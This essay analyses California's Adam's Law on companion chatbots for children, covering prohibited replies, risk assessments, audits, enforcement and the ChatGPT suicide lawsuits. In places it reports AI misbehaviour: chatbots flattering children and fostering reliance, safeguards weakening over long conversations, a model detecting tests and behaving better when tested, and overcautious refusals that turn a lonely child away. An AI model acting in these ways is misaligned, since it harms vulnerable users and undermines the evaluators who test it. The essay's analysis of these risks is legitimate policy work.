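Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she ate lunch alone again and that it is the only one who listens to her. She asks it to say something nice.

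The chatbot could reply that it understands her better than anyone at school ever will, and that it will always be there. She might well like that answer best, and so might raters comparing answers in training. But the answer claims a special understanding and invites her to rely on the chatbot for comfort, so operators are supposed to prevent it under the law.

The chatbot could instead reply that it is an AI, that it cannot help with emotional matters, and that she should talk to a trusted adult. Nothing on the list forbids this reply, but it is a bad one because it turns her away just after she has said that nobody listens to her.

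A better reply would say that eating alone day after day is hard, and ask whether something had happened or it had been building for a while. It could ask if she used to sit with anyone and offer to help her work out what to say to them tomorrow. It could praise something specific, such as her saying plainly what was wrong, since the law restricts only disproportionate praise. It might also suggest a school counsellor, but not as a way to end the conversation.

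The rules are hard to apply to short phrases. "I'm so glad you told me" literally claims an emotion, and "you can talk to me any time" could count as encouraging reliance. A cautious operator might train its model to avoid both, and the replies would still be warm enough. Removing every sympathetic word would be a mistake, because no sensible prosecutor would bring a case over "I'm sorry to hear that."

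If she added that she could not talk at home because her father hit her, the chatbot could tell her about child protection services and helplines, which the law expressly allows. The law refers to an "appropriate adult", so the chatbot could also suggest someone other than a parent.

The case is harder if she has the same conversation every night for two months. Each reply could be as good as the one described above, and she could still come to depend on them. Because she is under 16, the chatbot's memory is off by default. This is meant to weaken her attachment, but it would also prevent the chatbot from detecting that she had been there the night before. The operator may keep information necessary for her safety, but it is not clear that information about ordinary loneliness qualifies.

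### Too weak for some, too vague for others

The Children's Advocacy Institute wrote its letter on 9 April, when the bills barred chatbots only from "claiming" to be sentient, conscious or human. It argued that children can take a chatbot for a friend because of how it behaves, even if it never makes such claims. It compared affectionate chatbots to romance scams, in which a fraudster fakes love to get money, and wanted the law to forbid companies from programming chatbots to be affectionate.

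The institute invented two chatbot replies that it thought the bill's reminders and time limits would not prevent. In one, the chatbot tells the child "I am not a human, but does that matter?" and calls itself her friend. In the other, it says that "only a law could ever make me leave you" and that its feelings for her will last forever.

The comparison with fraud is weaker than the rest of the argument. The institute concedes that a lonely child may know the chatbot isn't human and not care, in which case the harm doesn't come from deception about whether it is human. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to the institute's main point, that a chatbot's manner matters more than its claims.

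The institute also objected that the bill's ban on sycophancy would not cover false empathy. The institute used a dictionary definition of sycophancy as insincere praise, but the bill's own definition was wider. Children Now, which supported the bill, raised a similar concern and asked for rules on chatbots that appear "friendly or romantic".

The first August rewrite addressed much of this by replacing "excessively sycophantic" with specific items on romance, special relationships, emotional attachment, reliance and flattery. Drafts published by CalMatters show that the 28 August rewrite then changed several of these items.

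| Subject | First August rewrite | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to the child | Covered | Removed |
| Special relationship | Claiming one, or a special understanding | Claiming an understanding based on one |
| What the chatbot claims to be | Sentient, conscious or human | Also capable of emotion |
| Emotional support | Encouraging "continued reliance" | Encouraging any "reliance" |
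| Parental controls | Helping a child get around them | Encouraging or instructing a child to do so |
| Unsafe circumstances | Allows "information or support" | Allows "information or resources" |

These changes widened the list in some places and narrowed it in others. The list now covers the institute's second invented reply, because the chatbot claims to have lasting feelings. It probably no longer covers the first, because the drafters removed emotional attachment and narrowed the item on special relationships. A chatbot may tell a child that it is her friend, provided it doesn't encourage her to rely on it, but a 13-year-old may well not notice the difference.

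The list does avoid another of the institute's objections, that the bill protected children only from "severe" psychological harm. An operator must take reasonable measures against flattery or romance whether or not the child suffers severe harm.

Businesses had the opposite complaint. The American Innovators Network argued that the ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to comply with, and warned of censorship and a possible conflict with the First Amendment. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that the rules on diagnosis, treatment and discouraging breaks did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation.

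Dropping "excessively sycophantic" partly addressed the first complaint, although "excessive praise" is also vague. Requiring only reasonable measures helped more, because an operator that honestly tries to comply no longer breaks the law each time it misjudges a reply. The wording on diagnosis, treatment and breaks did not change.

Vague rules could also hurt children who have nobody else to talk to, especially those with a violent parent, no counsellor and few friends. An operator rarely gets into trouble for refusing to discuss a child's feelings, while a warm reply might look like encouraging reliance. If the operator's lawyers choose the course that is safer for the company, its chatbot will usually refuse, as in the example above.

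How much they would lose is uncertain. *Governing Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser and colleagues, 2026), which the Assembly committee's staff quoted, says that companion chatbots often complement human relationships and can provide company during stress, loss, illness or limited access to human support. It also warns that emotional reliance can crowd out human relationships, and that such easy conversations may lead users, particularly younger ones, to expect other people to be more available and responsive than they are. Minnesota's attorney general accepted that several studies had found that overall benefits were possible, but doubted that the products were reliably safe. The 21-day trial of an AI companion found no overall effect on loneliness. None of this evidence measures what happens to an isolated child when a chatbot stops offering comfort, so it gives no good reason to stop offering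 it.

The Legislature protected only part of that comfort when it changed "support" to "resources" on 28 August. The change made clear that a chatbot may give a bullied child a phone number, but left the operator to guess how much sympathy the chatbot may express with it. Restoring "support" would remove some of that doubt without weakening any item on the list.

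## Risk assessments and independent audits

Because parents cannot inspect the precautions a company takes against harmful replies, Adam's Law requires operators that allow child users to assess the risks before they release a chatbot, and later to have an outside auditor check their controls. No other US law requires companion chatbot operators to do either, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

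### Before a release

From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. An update counts if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, the assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the operator's methods. The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe its own tests, and list any child-safety experts who helped design them. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found, and document them.

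Suppose a company wants to add a voice to its homework tutor. It repeats its self-harm tests aloud and finds that the tutor misses hints it would have caught in writing. The company could run each spoken message through its existing text classifier, then test again. It would not need to repeat the tests if it only changed the colour of a button.

The April text would also have required operators to assess risks every year, consider how they differed between age groups, and use data from real conversations, but these requirements were dropped. The last rewrite, on 28 August, also removed a July 2027 deadline for assessing chatbots already on the market. A chatbot released in June 2027 will need no assessment until its operator changes it substantially. This makes little difference to ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates often, but a small app could go unassessed for years.

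Operators don't have to publish their assessments or send them to the state. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that compulsory disclosure would make companies less candid and invite lawsuits, according to the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis. The argument has some merit, since an engineer who expects to see a memo in court will write a blander one. But without publication, outsiders cannot tell a careful assessment from a thin one, and 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asking them to commit to releasing safety results before each launch.

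### What counts as a covered harm

The assessment has to address four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- physical or financial harm that an operator could reasonably foresee
- psychological or emotional harm, if it is foreseeable and would be severe for "a reasonable child"
- a "highly offensive" invasion of legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

Businesses found the original wording too loose. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition called the bill "an important step in the right direction". It asked for the items on privacy and discrimination to refer to existing law, and the drafters agreed, but they kept the item on psychological harm. The Senate privacy committee's April analysis records the coalition's objection that this item was "incredibly difficult to interpret, let alone implement",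 because auditors and courts would have to imagine how a hypothetical child would react.

The objection is partly fair, because a remark that frightens an eight-year-old may only amuse a 17-year-old, and the law treats both as children. An operator can account for much of this difference by testing separately for each age bracket it receives from phones, which is roughly what the April text would have required.

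The "reasonable child" standard also creates a problem for children. A teenager who is already depressed may suffer severe distress, without physical injury, from a reply that most children would shrug off, and an operator could argue that this is not a covered harm. The item on physical harm has no such limit, so suicide and self-harm count whenever they are reasonably foreseeable, however vulnerable the child.

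### A general duty that lasted 11 days

For a short time, the bill would also have made operators responsible for the level of risk their chatbots posed to minors. The rewrite of 17 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026) replaced a duty to mitigate any child safety risk with a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor".

The 28 August rewrite deleted the general duty and brought back the duty to mitigate, but only for risks "identified in the risk assessment". Senate staff had proposed amendments in April to avoid that limit. This provision now does not require an operator to address a danger it overlooks, although a prosecutor could argue that an assessment with an obvious omission was not "comprehensive", as the law requires.

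The general duty would have been most useful for replies that the law's list of 14 prohibited outputs does not cover. One example is the AI companion that treated a trip into the woods as an adventure when a supposed teenager said she was hearing voices. A prosecutor could have argued that a chatbot prone to such replies was unreasonably dangerous, without having to match them to an item on the list.

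The case against the duty was that it combined two vague standards, "unreasonable risk" and "severe" harm to a "reasonable child", and made companies liable for guessing wrong. The coalition's complaint about covered harm would have been much stronger if the duty had survived. In the final law, the definition of covered harm mostly determines what operators must test for, so a loose definition causes fewer problems. The Legislature could have kept a narrower duty that covered only physical harm, where the definition is clearest.

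### Testing a long conversation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or scripted conversations with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can compare chatbots. The law does not name a benchmark, set a passing score, or specify how long a test conversation should be. Leaving out the length is a serious omission because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as conversations grow longer.

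In a risk assessment, an operator could have accurately cited GPT-4o's perfect score on single requests for self-harm instructions without mentioning that the model failed about one time in four in dialogues with several rounds. Even the Youth AI Safety Institute's simulated conversations lasted an hour at most, far shorter than Adam Raine's months of use.

A better test would make the same final request after one message, 50 messages and 500, and compare the answers. It would take too many conversations to type by hand, so the operator would probably have a second language model play the teenager. Even if a chatbot handled 300 such conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, 100,000 similar conversations with real children would include about 1,000 failures.

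Simulated teenagers may also be too easy to recognise. The Children's Advocacy Institute warned legislators about "the AI cheating", and a model that detects a test might well respond more carefully than it would to a child. The best check is to compare test results with real conversations, so the loss of the April requirement to use real data matters. Operators may still make this comparison voluntarily, since the law allows them to use children's chats to protect users' safety.

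Developers can also train a model on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or not, and the score then means little. The drafters were therefore right to make operators justify relying on public benchmarks alone. But an operator that writes its own tests can make them easy, and only an outsider is likely to object.

### What the auditor checks, and when

A chatbot already available to the public must have its first independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the main duties begin. A chatbot that comes out after 1 January 2029 needs an audit before its release. Further audits follow every two years.

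An operator needs an extra audit before a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. Because an audit costs money and delays the launch, the operator has an incentive to conclude that the risk does not increase. The next auditor could question that conclusion, but possibly not until two years later.

The draft before the 28 August rewrite required the auditor to report whether the operator had "substantially complied" with the law. The final text instead requires the auditor to assess the operator's "internal controls, processes, and systems" and report whether the operator has adopted policies to comply and followed them.

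An auditor might therefore confirm that a company has a crisis response protocol, trains its reviewers and tests its chatbot every week, without independently measuring how often the chatbot fails a suicidal child. The report must include documentation of the tests the operator used to judge its mitigations, so it should contain the company's own results. Auditors can also run their own tests, and a good one would, but the law doesn't require it.

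The operator must give the auditor all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. The operator may require the auditor to read the documents on company premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for files that include children's private conversations, but are harder to justify for safety test results.

### AB 1405 and the two audit sections

The Legislature wrote two versions of the audit section, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for them. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reported that he signed it together with SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

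The version of the audit section written to work with AB 1405 applies if that bill takes effect by 1 January 2027. The bill should meet that deadline, because most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, as GovBuddy's *AB 109* (2026) explains. Some of AB 1405's duties start later, but that does not ordinarily delay the act's effective date.

The version that applies has no detailed rules on auditors' independence. The unused version barred operators from tying an auditor's payment to the result, and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own rules. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant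 role in the subject of the audit. They must sign the report, though not under penalty of perjury, and describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, which is a useful check on companies that restrict what auditors can see.

An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company next year, or to win its next audit in two years, has an incentive to be lenient.

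Auditors also don't have to register until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. Companies will have to carry out most of those audits in 2028, before registration is required, and AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors. Adam's Law requires an "independent third-party auditor" but does not define independence. Accounting firms may be the safest choice for the first audits, because licensed accountants have professional rules that AB 1405 accepts in place of its own standards.

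A longer-lasting gap may arise because AB 1405 does not affect audits under any law that becomes "operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". The audit section of Adam's Law probably becomes operative in January 2027, two years before auditors must register, so an auditor could argue that AB 1405 never applies to child safety audits. A court would probably reject this argument, because the Legislature left the independence rules out of one version of the section on the assumption that AB 1405 would supply them. The final definition of a child safety audit also closely follows AB 1405's definition of the audits it covers. The Legislature could settle the point with one sentence in a later bill, which could also apply the independence rules to the 2028 audits.

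### Who sees the results

The auditor gives the full report to the operator, which must keep it while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, again not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator posts a shorter summary on its website.

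The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private details. The report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law. The drafts published by CalMatters would have released much more.

| | April text | 17 August draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit of an existing chatbot | Within 180 days of the Attorney General's rules, due by January 2028 | By 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
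| Later audits | Every year | Every two years, and before any substantial modification | Every two years, and before a modification that the operator finds riskier |
| What the Attorney General receives | The full report, from the auditor | The full report, from the auditor | A summary, from the operator |
| What the public sees | A yearly report by the Attorney General | The full report, with redactions | A high-level summary by the operator |
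| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | Access to anonymised audit data | No access |

The slower schedule is easier to defend than the secrecy. Under the April text, the first audits could have come as late as mid-2028, only six months earlier than under the final law. A large operator would have needed five audits by the end of 2032, compared with two under the final law. Industry demanded the move to a two-year cycle, but Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to protect adults as well as children, had also recommended it.

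Business groups also objected to audits more broadly. The coalition said that the audits required by European law were expensive and led to "a continuous loop of auditing", presumably meaning the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. TechNet said that outside audits did not necessarily produce better results than strong internal testing. The committee's summary gives no figures for either claim, and both groups represent companies that would have to pay for the audits. A two-year cycle addresses much of the complaint about a loop. Outside audits are also meant to let someone outside the company check that the testing happened, which TechNet's comparison leaves out.

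Unlike the two-year cycle, secrecy makes it harder to compare companies. The Attorney General's yearly report would have included compliance rates, common failings and emerging risks across the industry, which no single operator's summary can show. Under the final law, the Attorney General must decide whether there is cause to request a full report, relying partly on a summary the company wrote. Publishing redacted reports, as the 17 August draft proposed, would have cost the state little and let parents and researchers make those comparisons.

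### The cost to small companies

Until 2032, an operator is exempt from audits if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was under $500 million. It must still assess risks and follow the rest of the law.

The startups object to audits because much of the cost does not shrink with the company. If an audit cost $500,000, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 10% at one earning $5 million, and the smaller company might reasonably decide to exclude children instead. The American Innovators Network made the same argument about yearly risk assessments, and the Legislature partly addressed it by dropping the yearly requirement and allowing one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

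But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The section would exempt a low-revenue role-play app with two million teenage users but not a large company whose chatbot few children use. Nobody knows how many services the exemption will cover. The California Legislature's fiscal staff could not say how many operators the state had, and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide. The section also counts the operator's revenue without mentioning its parent company, so a large firm might try to qualify by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.

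The exemption ends for every company in January 2032. From then on, even a startup with two employees and no revenue will need an audit before it can release its first chatbot for children. The startups' argument is strongest on this point. A threshold based on the number of child users would serve both sides better, because it would exempt new companies while they have few child users and cover popular apps however little money they make.

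### Where to report an incident

Audits every two years will miss many problems, so the law also creates two ways to report them as they happen. From 1 July 2027, each operator that admits children must let third parties report incidents involving a child safety risk directly to the company. A parent or teacher could use this to report a chatbot that urges a child to skip meals. By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots.

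The company can act fastest, because it can find the conversation and change the chatbot. The Attorney General can see patterns across companies, and several similar complaints could provide the "cause" needed to request a full audit report. A parent with a serious complaint therefore has good reason to use both channels once they exist.

The law does not require operators to answer or investigate reports, or to publish how many they receive. Until 28 August, the bill included a provision letting people who used an operator's reporting channel read summaries of other substantiated reports. Without that provision, a mother who reports a chatbot character for telling her son to hide their chats cannot find out whether other parents have reported the same character.

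## Enforcement, and challenges in court

Audits and incident reports protect children only if someone can make operators act on them. Adam's Law lets public prosecutors sue operators over any violation, and lets harmed children, or parents acting for them, sue over some violations.

### Penalties and family lawsuits

Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, the Attorney General, district attorneys and the lawyers for some cities and counties can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, also per child.

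Suppose a software update switches push notifications back on for 1,000 children whose parents have not allowed them. That is one violation affecting 1,000 children. If the operator was careless, the maximum penalty is $5,000 per child, or $5 million. If a manager did it on purpose to increase use, the maximum is $15 million. If the same update also removed the two-hour daily limit, there would be two violations and each maximum would double.

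A court can order much less. For an operator with yearly revenue of $500 million, a $5 million penalty is 1% of revenue, which is unpleasant but bearable. But if the update reached two million children, the maximum for negligence under the formula would be $10 billion. A judge is unlikely to order anything close to that, partly because the constitution forbids excessive fines.

The law does not define an "affected child". A child who receives a forbidden notification is clearly affected. If an operator has no crisis response protocol, the affected children could be all its child users or only those who were at risk. For a service with a million teenage users, 1,500 of them at risk, the maximum for negligence would be $5 billion if all of them count as affected and $7.5 million if only those at risk do.

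The April text set the same dollar amounts per violation but did not multiply them by the number of children, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An operator could have argued that one faulty update was one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The final law is stronger on this point than the draft Maria Raine supported.

The penalty goes to the office that brought the case, or to a special enforcement fund if the Attorney General brought it. That gives a county prosecutor a reason to take on an expensive case, but also a reason to choose defendants for their wealth rather than the danger they pose. Among prosecutors, only the Attorney General can ask for an injunction, a court order to change the product, so a district attorney who wins a penalty cannot also force the operator to fix its chatbot.

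Families have a narrower right to sue, which covers the crisis response protocol, usage reminders and similar safeguards, default settings and parental controls, notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the 14 kinds of output that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Those outputs include advertising during a chat that breaks the law's advertising rules, but families cannot sue over advertising elsewhere in the app. They also cannot sue under Adam's Law over age checks, risk assessments, the sale of a child's data, audits or the preservation of chats after serious self-harm, though they can complain to the Attorney General if an operator wrongly deletes a child's chats.

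The child must also have suffered actual harm. Physical harm has no minimum, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". California courts usually take that to mean distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. For a teenager who is already depressed, this test raises the same difficulty as the "reasonable child" standard for covered harms.

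The financial threshold mostly blocks suits over small losses that many children share. If a chatbot persuaded 10,000 children to spend $800 each on gifts to keep its friendship, they would lose $8 million in total, but no family could sue over the money. A prosecutor could seek up to $50 million for negligence, so enforcement would depend on a government lawyer deciding to bring a case.

| | SB 243 | SB 1119, April 2026 | Adam's Law |
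|---|---|---|---|
| Duties a harmed person can enforce | All | All | Five groups of duties |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |
| Threshold | Injury | Actual harm | Over $1,000 if financial; serious distress if emotional |
| Legal fees if the family wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. They matter most against a very rich company, which might treat ordinary compensation as a running cost. The bill explicitly included punitive damages until the rewrite of 28 August. A family could still ask for them under the clause allowing "any other relief the court deems proper", but a judge would notice that the drafters had removed the explicit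 reference.

Under SB 243, a successful plaintiff receives at least $1,000. Adam's Law instead uses that figure as a threshold, so a child must lose $1,000 before suing over financial harm. SB 243's minimum still applies to violations of its suicide protocol, so a family may want to sue under both laws.

Families face a worse obstacle when an operator gets a child's age wrong. The duties they can enforce bind only operators that allow child users "once age has been determined", and only prosecutors can enforce the duty to determine it. Suppose an operator says its app is for adults only but never checks anyone's age, and a 14-year-old comes to harm on it. The operator could argue that it never allowed child users and so owed her none of the duties her family can enforce. Her family could reply that an operator which does not determine age must treat everyone as a child. The family's reading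 of section 21811 is the better one, but they would have to win that argument before a court considered what the chatbot had done to her. The Legislature could fix this by adding the age section to the list of duties families can enforce.

### Why ordinary lawsuits remain open

The Raines cannot use the law named after their son because its main duties begin more than two years after he died. Their suit relies on older law, which section 21817 also leaves in place for future families. Adam's Law bars private plaintiffs from suing over violations of it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but it does not bar claims for negligence, defective products or wrongful death.

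The family's *First Amended Complaint* claims negligence and strict product liability, each for both defective design and failure to warn. A plaintiff who claims negligence has to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability doesn't require this, but the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective, for example because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that the defect caused the harm. The suit also claims wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

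The Raines are suing both for their own loss and as Adam's successors, who can bring the claims he could have brought had he lived. California does not allow punitive damages for wrongful death, but it does allow them on a claim inherited from the person who died. Adam's Law covers only harm to the child, so bereaved parents will need the older wrongful death law to recover for their own loss.

After July 2027, the new duties may also help families in ordinary negligence suits. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A family might use that presumption even for duties it cannot enforce directly, such as age checks. An operator would answer that the Legislature deliberately gave families no right to enforce those duties, and a court could accept either argument.

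A statutory duty is valuable because companies dispute whether ordinary law imposes one. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Warning strangers about a user differs from helping the user, so the outcome of that case would not settle the Raines' case. But if Adam's Law had been in force, nobody would need to argue about whether an operator owed a suicidal child a referral to a crisis line.

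### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The Raine case is now coordinated with other lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and other mental harm. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the coordination around the beginning of February 2026, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, including the Raines'. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that Murphy had paused them until a trial judge took over. The counts may differ because the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), left at least one other case for the trial judge to consider.

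By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases are coordinated, so he rules on the legal questions they share and supervises the exchange of evidence, but they remain separate, and each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. OpenAI has to produce its internal records on safety testing once instead of 33 times, which is a large advantage for families with small legal teams. But the Raines, who sued in August 2025, may have to wait for newer cases.

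One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes a religious boy, the youngest of five, who had taken up painting. He used ChatGPT for schoolwork and to explore questions of faith. His family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophical mentor, introduced bleak ideas about existence unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is one side's account, and causation remains nearly as hard to prove as in Adam's case.

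The Habib case matters for two other reasons. Mathias died more than seven months after OpenAI announced its safety improvements in response to the Raines, so the company cannot treat his case as a complaint about a version it had already promised to fix. He also lived in Lebanon, where Adam's Law probably does not protect children because it regulates companies that offer chatbots to users in California. His father can still bring an ordinary suit where OpenAI is based.

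Related cases are also going ahead in federal court. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit over a murder-suicide, although another suit over the same events was pending in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that he doubted the state case would resolve everything. A federal judge and a state judge could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

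### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability covers products, not services. OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service. On 1 December, Focal News described this as still a central question. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically treated software as a service, so OpenAI's argument is not unusual.

In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide whose errors had led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not, and it feared that strict liability for ideas would make authors afraid to publish. A chatbot also does its harm through words, but it writes them for one person and can remember what that person said in earlier conversations.

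The most useful precedent for the Raines is Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) summarizes the decision fairly, but the ruling came at a stage when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It does not bind a California court, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle.

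If Schulman divided the Raines' claims the same way, much of their case could survive. Memory that is on by default, the lack of an age check and a classifier that triggers no action are all features of the app. A reply urging Adam to confide only in ChatGPT is expression, although his parents would say the design produced it. The division is workable for the features but harder to apply to sycophancy, which comes from training and reaches users only as words.

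National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts in California have already disagreed about whether product liability claims can be brought against social media companies. In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles rejected such claims but let negligence claims continue. A month later a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) argues that California should treat platform features as products, much as its courts modernised consumer protection a century ago. The argument is attractive for a chatbot, since the company designs it once and supplies it to millions of people who cannot inspect it.

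OpenAI could still lose the case even if it wins this argument. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. The jury awarded $6 million, and the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026). The California verdict shows that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for careless design without deciding that its service is a product. The families suing OpenAI would have more to prove in a negligence claim, but they would need much the same records of what the company tested and knew.

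National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the coordinated litigation the case that will rewrite the law on AI products. The litigation may do that, but a coordination order does not decide liability, and large groups of cases often settle before an appeals court can set a precedent for other cases.

### The states' lawsuits of October 2026

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. California was not among them. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, but that each state filed separately in its own courts.

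The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, safeguards that users can easily get around, and warnings from people inside the company. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

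A state that sues over deception generally has to prove what the company said and that it was misleading. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case, or that ChatGPT is a product. But general assurances of safety can be too vague to prove false, especially when the company has also published some of its own failures.

Adam's Law will give these states more company claims to test. From July 2027, operators that admit children must publish how their chatbots prevent harm and respond when they detect it. Arizona cannot enforce Adam's Law, but its prosecutors can treat a policy published in California as a specific claim and test whether the company follows it. Company lawyers know this, and will probably keep the published descriptions as general as the law allows.

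### Free speech

A company could ask a court to strike down Adam's Law, most likely under the First Amendment, which protects children's access to speech as well as adults'. Much depends on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Garcia's case, the judge said only that she was not prepared to hold that it did at that stage, but she let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech. That is probably the better argument for a company, because it doesn't require showing that anyone meant to express a particular reply. The First Amendment is also in dispute in the Florida State University case, where the widow told the court that free speech protections don't cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

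If a court does treat the output as speech, some of the law's provisions will be more at risk than others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff examined the notices and the advertising rules in April and expected both to survive. Courts usually allow a state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures, such as a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. They also give advertising less protection than other speech, and the state has a strong interest in protecting children from advertisements that sound like a friend's advice.

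The staff did not analyse the list of things a chatbot may not say, which is the part of the law most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The limits on romance, flattery and claims of emotion are restrictions based on content. If they apply to protected speech, a court would normally uphold them only if they served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Some restrictions would survive easily, since obscenity has no protection and a company has little right to tell a customer that its software is human. The rule on "excessive praise" would be much harder to defend.

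California lost a similar case in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to children. The court rejected California's argument that games were different because players take part in them. It also dismissed the state's research for showing correlation rather than causation. Most studies of heavy chatbot use have the same weakness, so the state would do better to rely on experiments. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking chatbots produced more attachment, would be among its best evidence, although the participants were adults.

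The time limits are easier to defend because they apply no matter what the child and the chatbot discuss. A company could object that a two-hour cap limits a teenager's access to lawful information unless a parent agrees. In the video game case, the court doubted that a state may block speech to children merely because their parents might disapprove. California would answer that the teenager can read the same information elsewhere, and that the cap restricts only one way of getting it.

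Recent Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that a challenge to the whole law would probably fail, while challenges to single provisions might succeed. In September 2025 the court left most of SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds, in force. It ruled against a provision that made platforms hide the number of likes from children by default, because that restriction depended on content. In 2026 the court considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which covers websites that children are likely to visit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, it rejected the claim that the whole code was an unlawful restriction on content, though courts have blocked parts of the code over free speech and vagueness.

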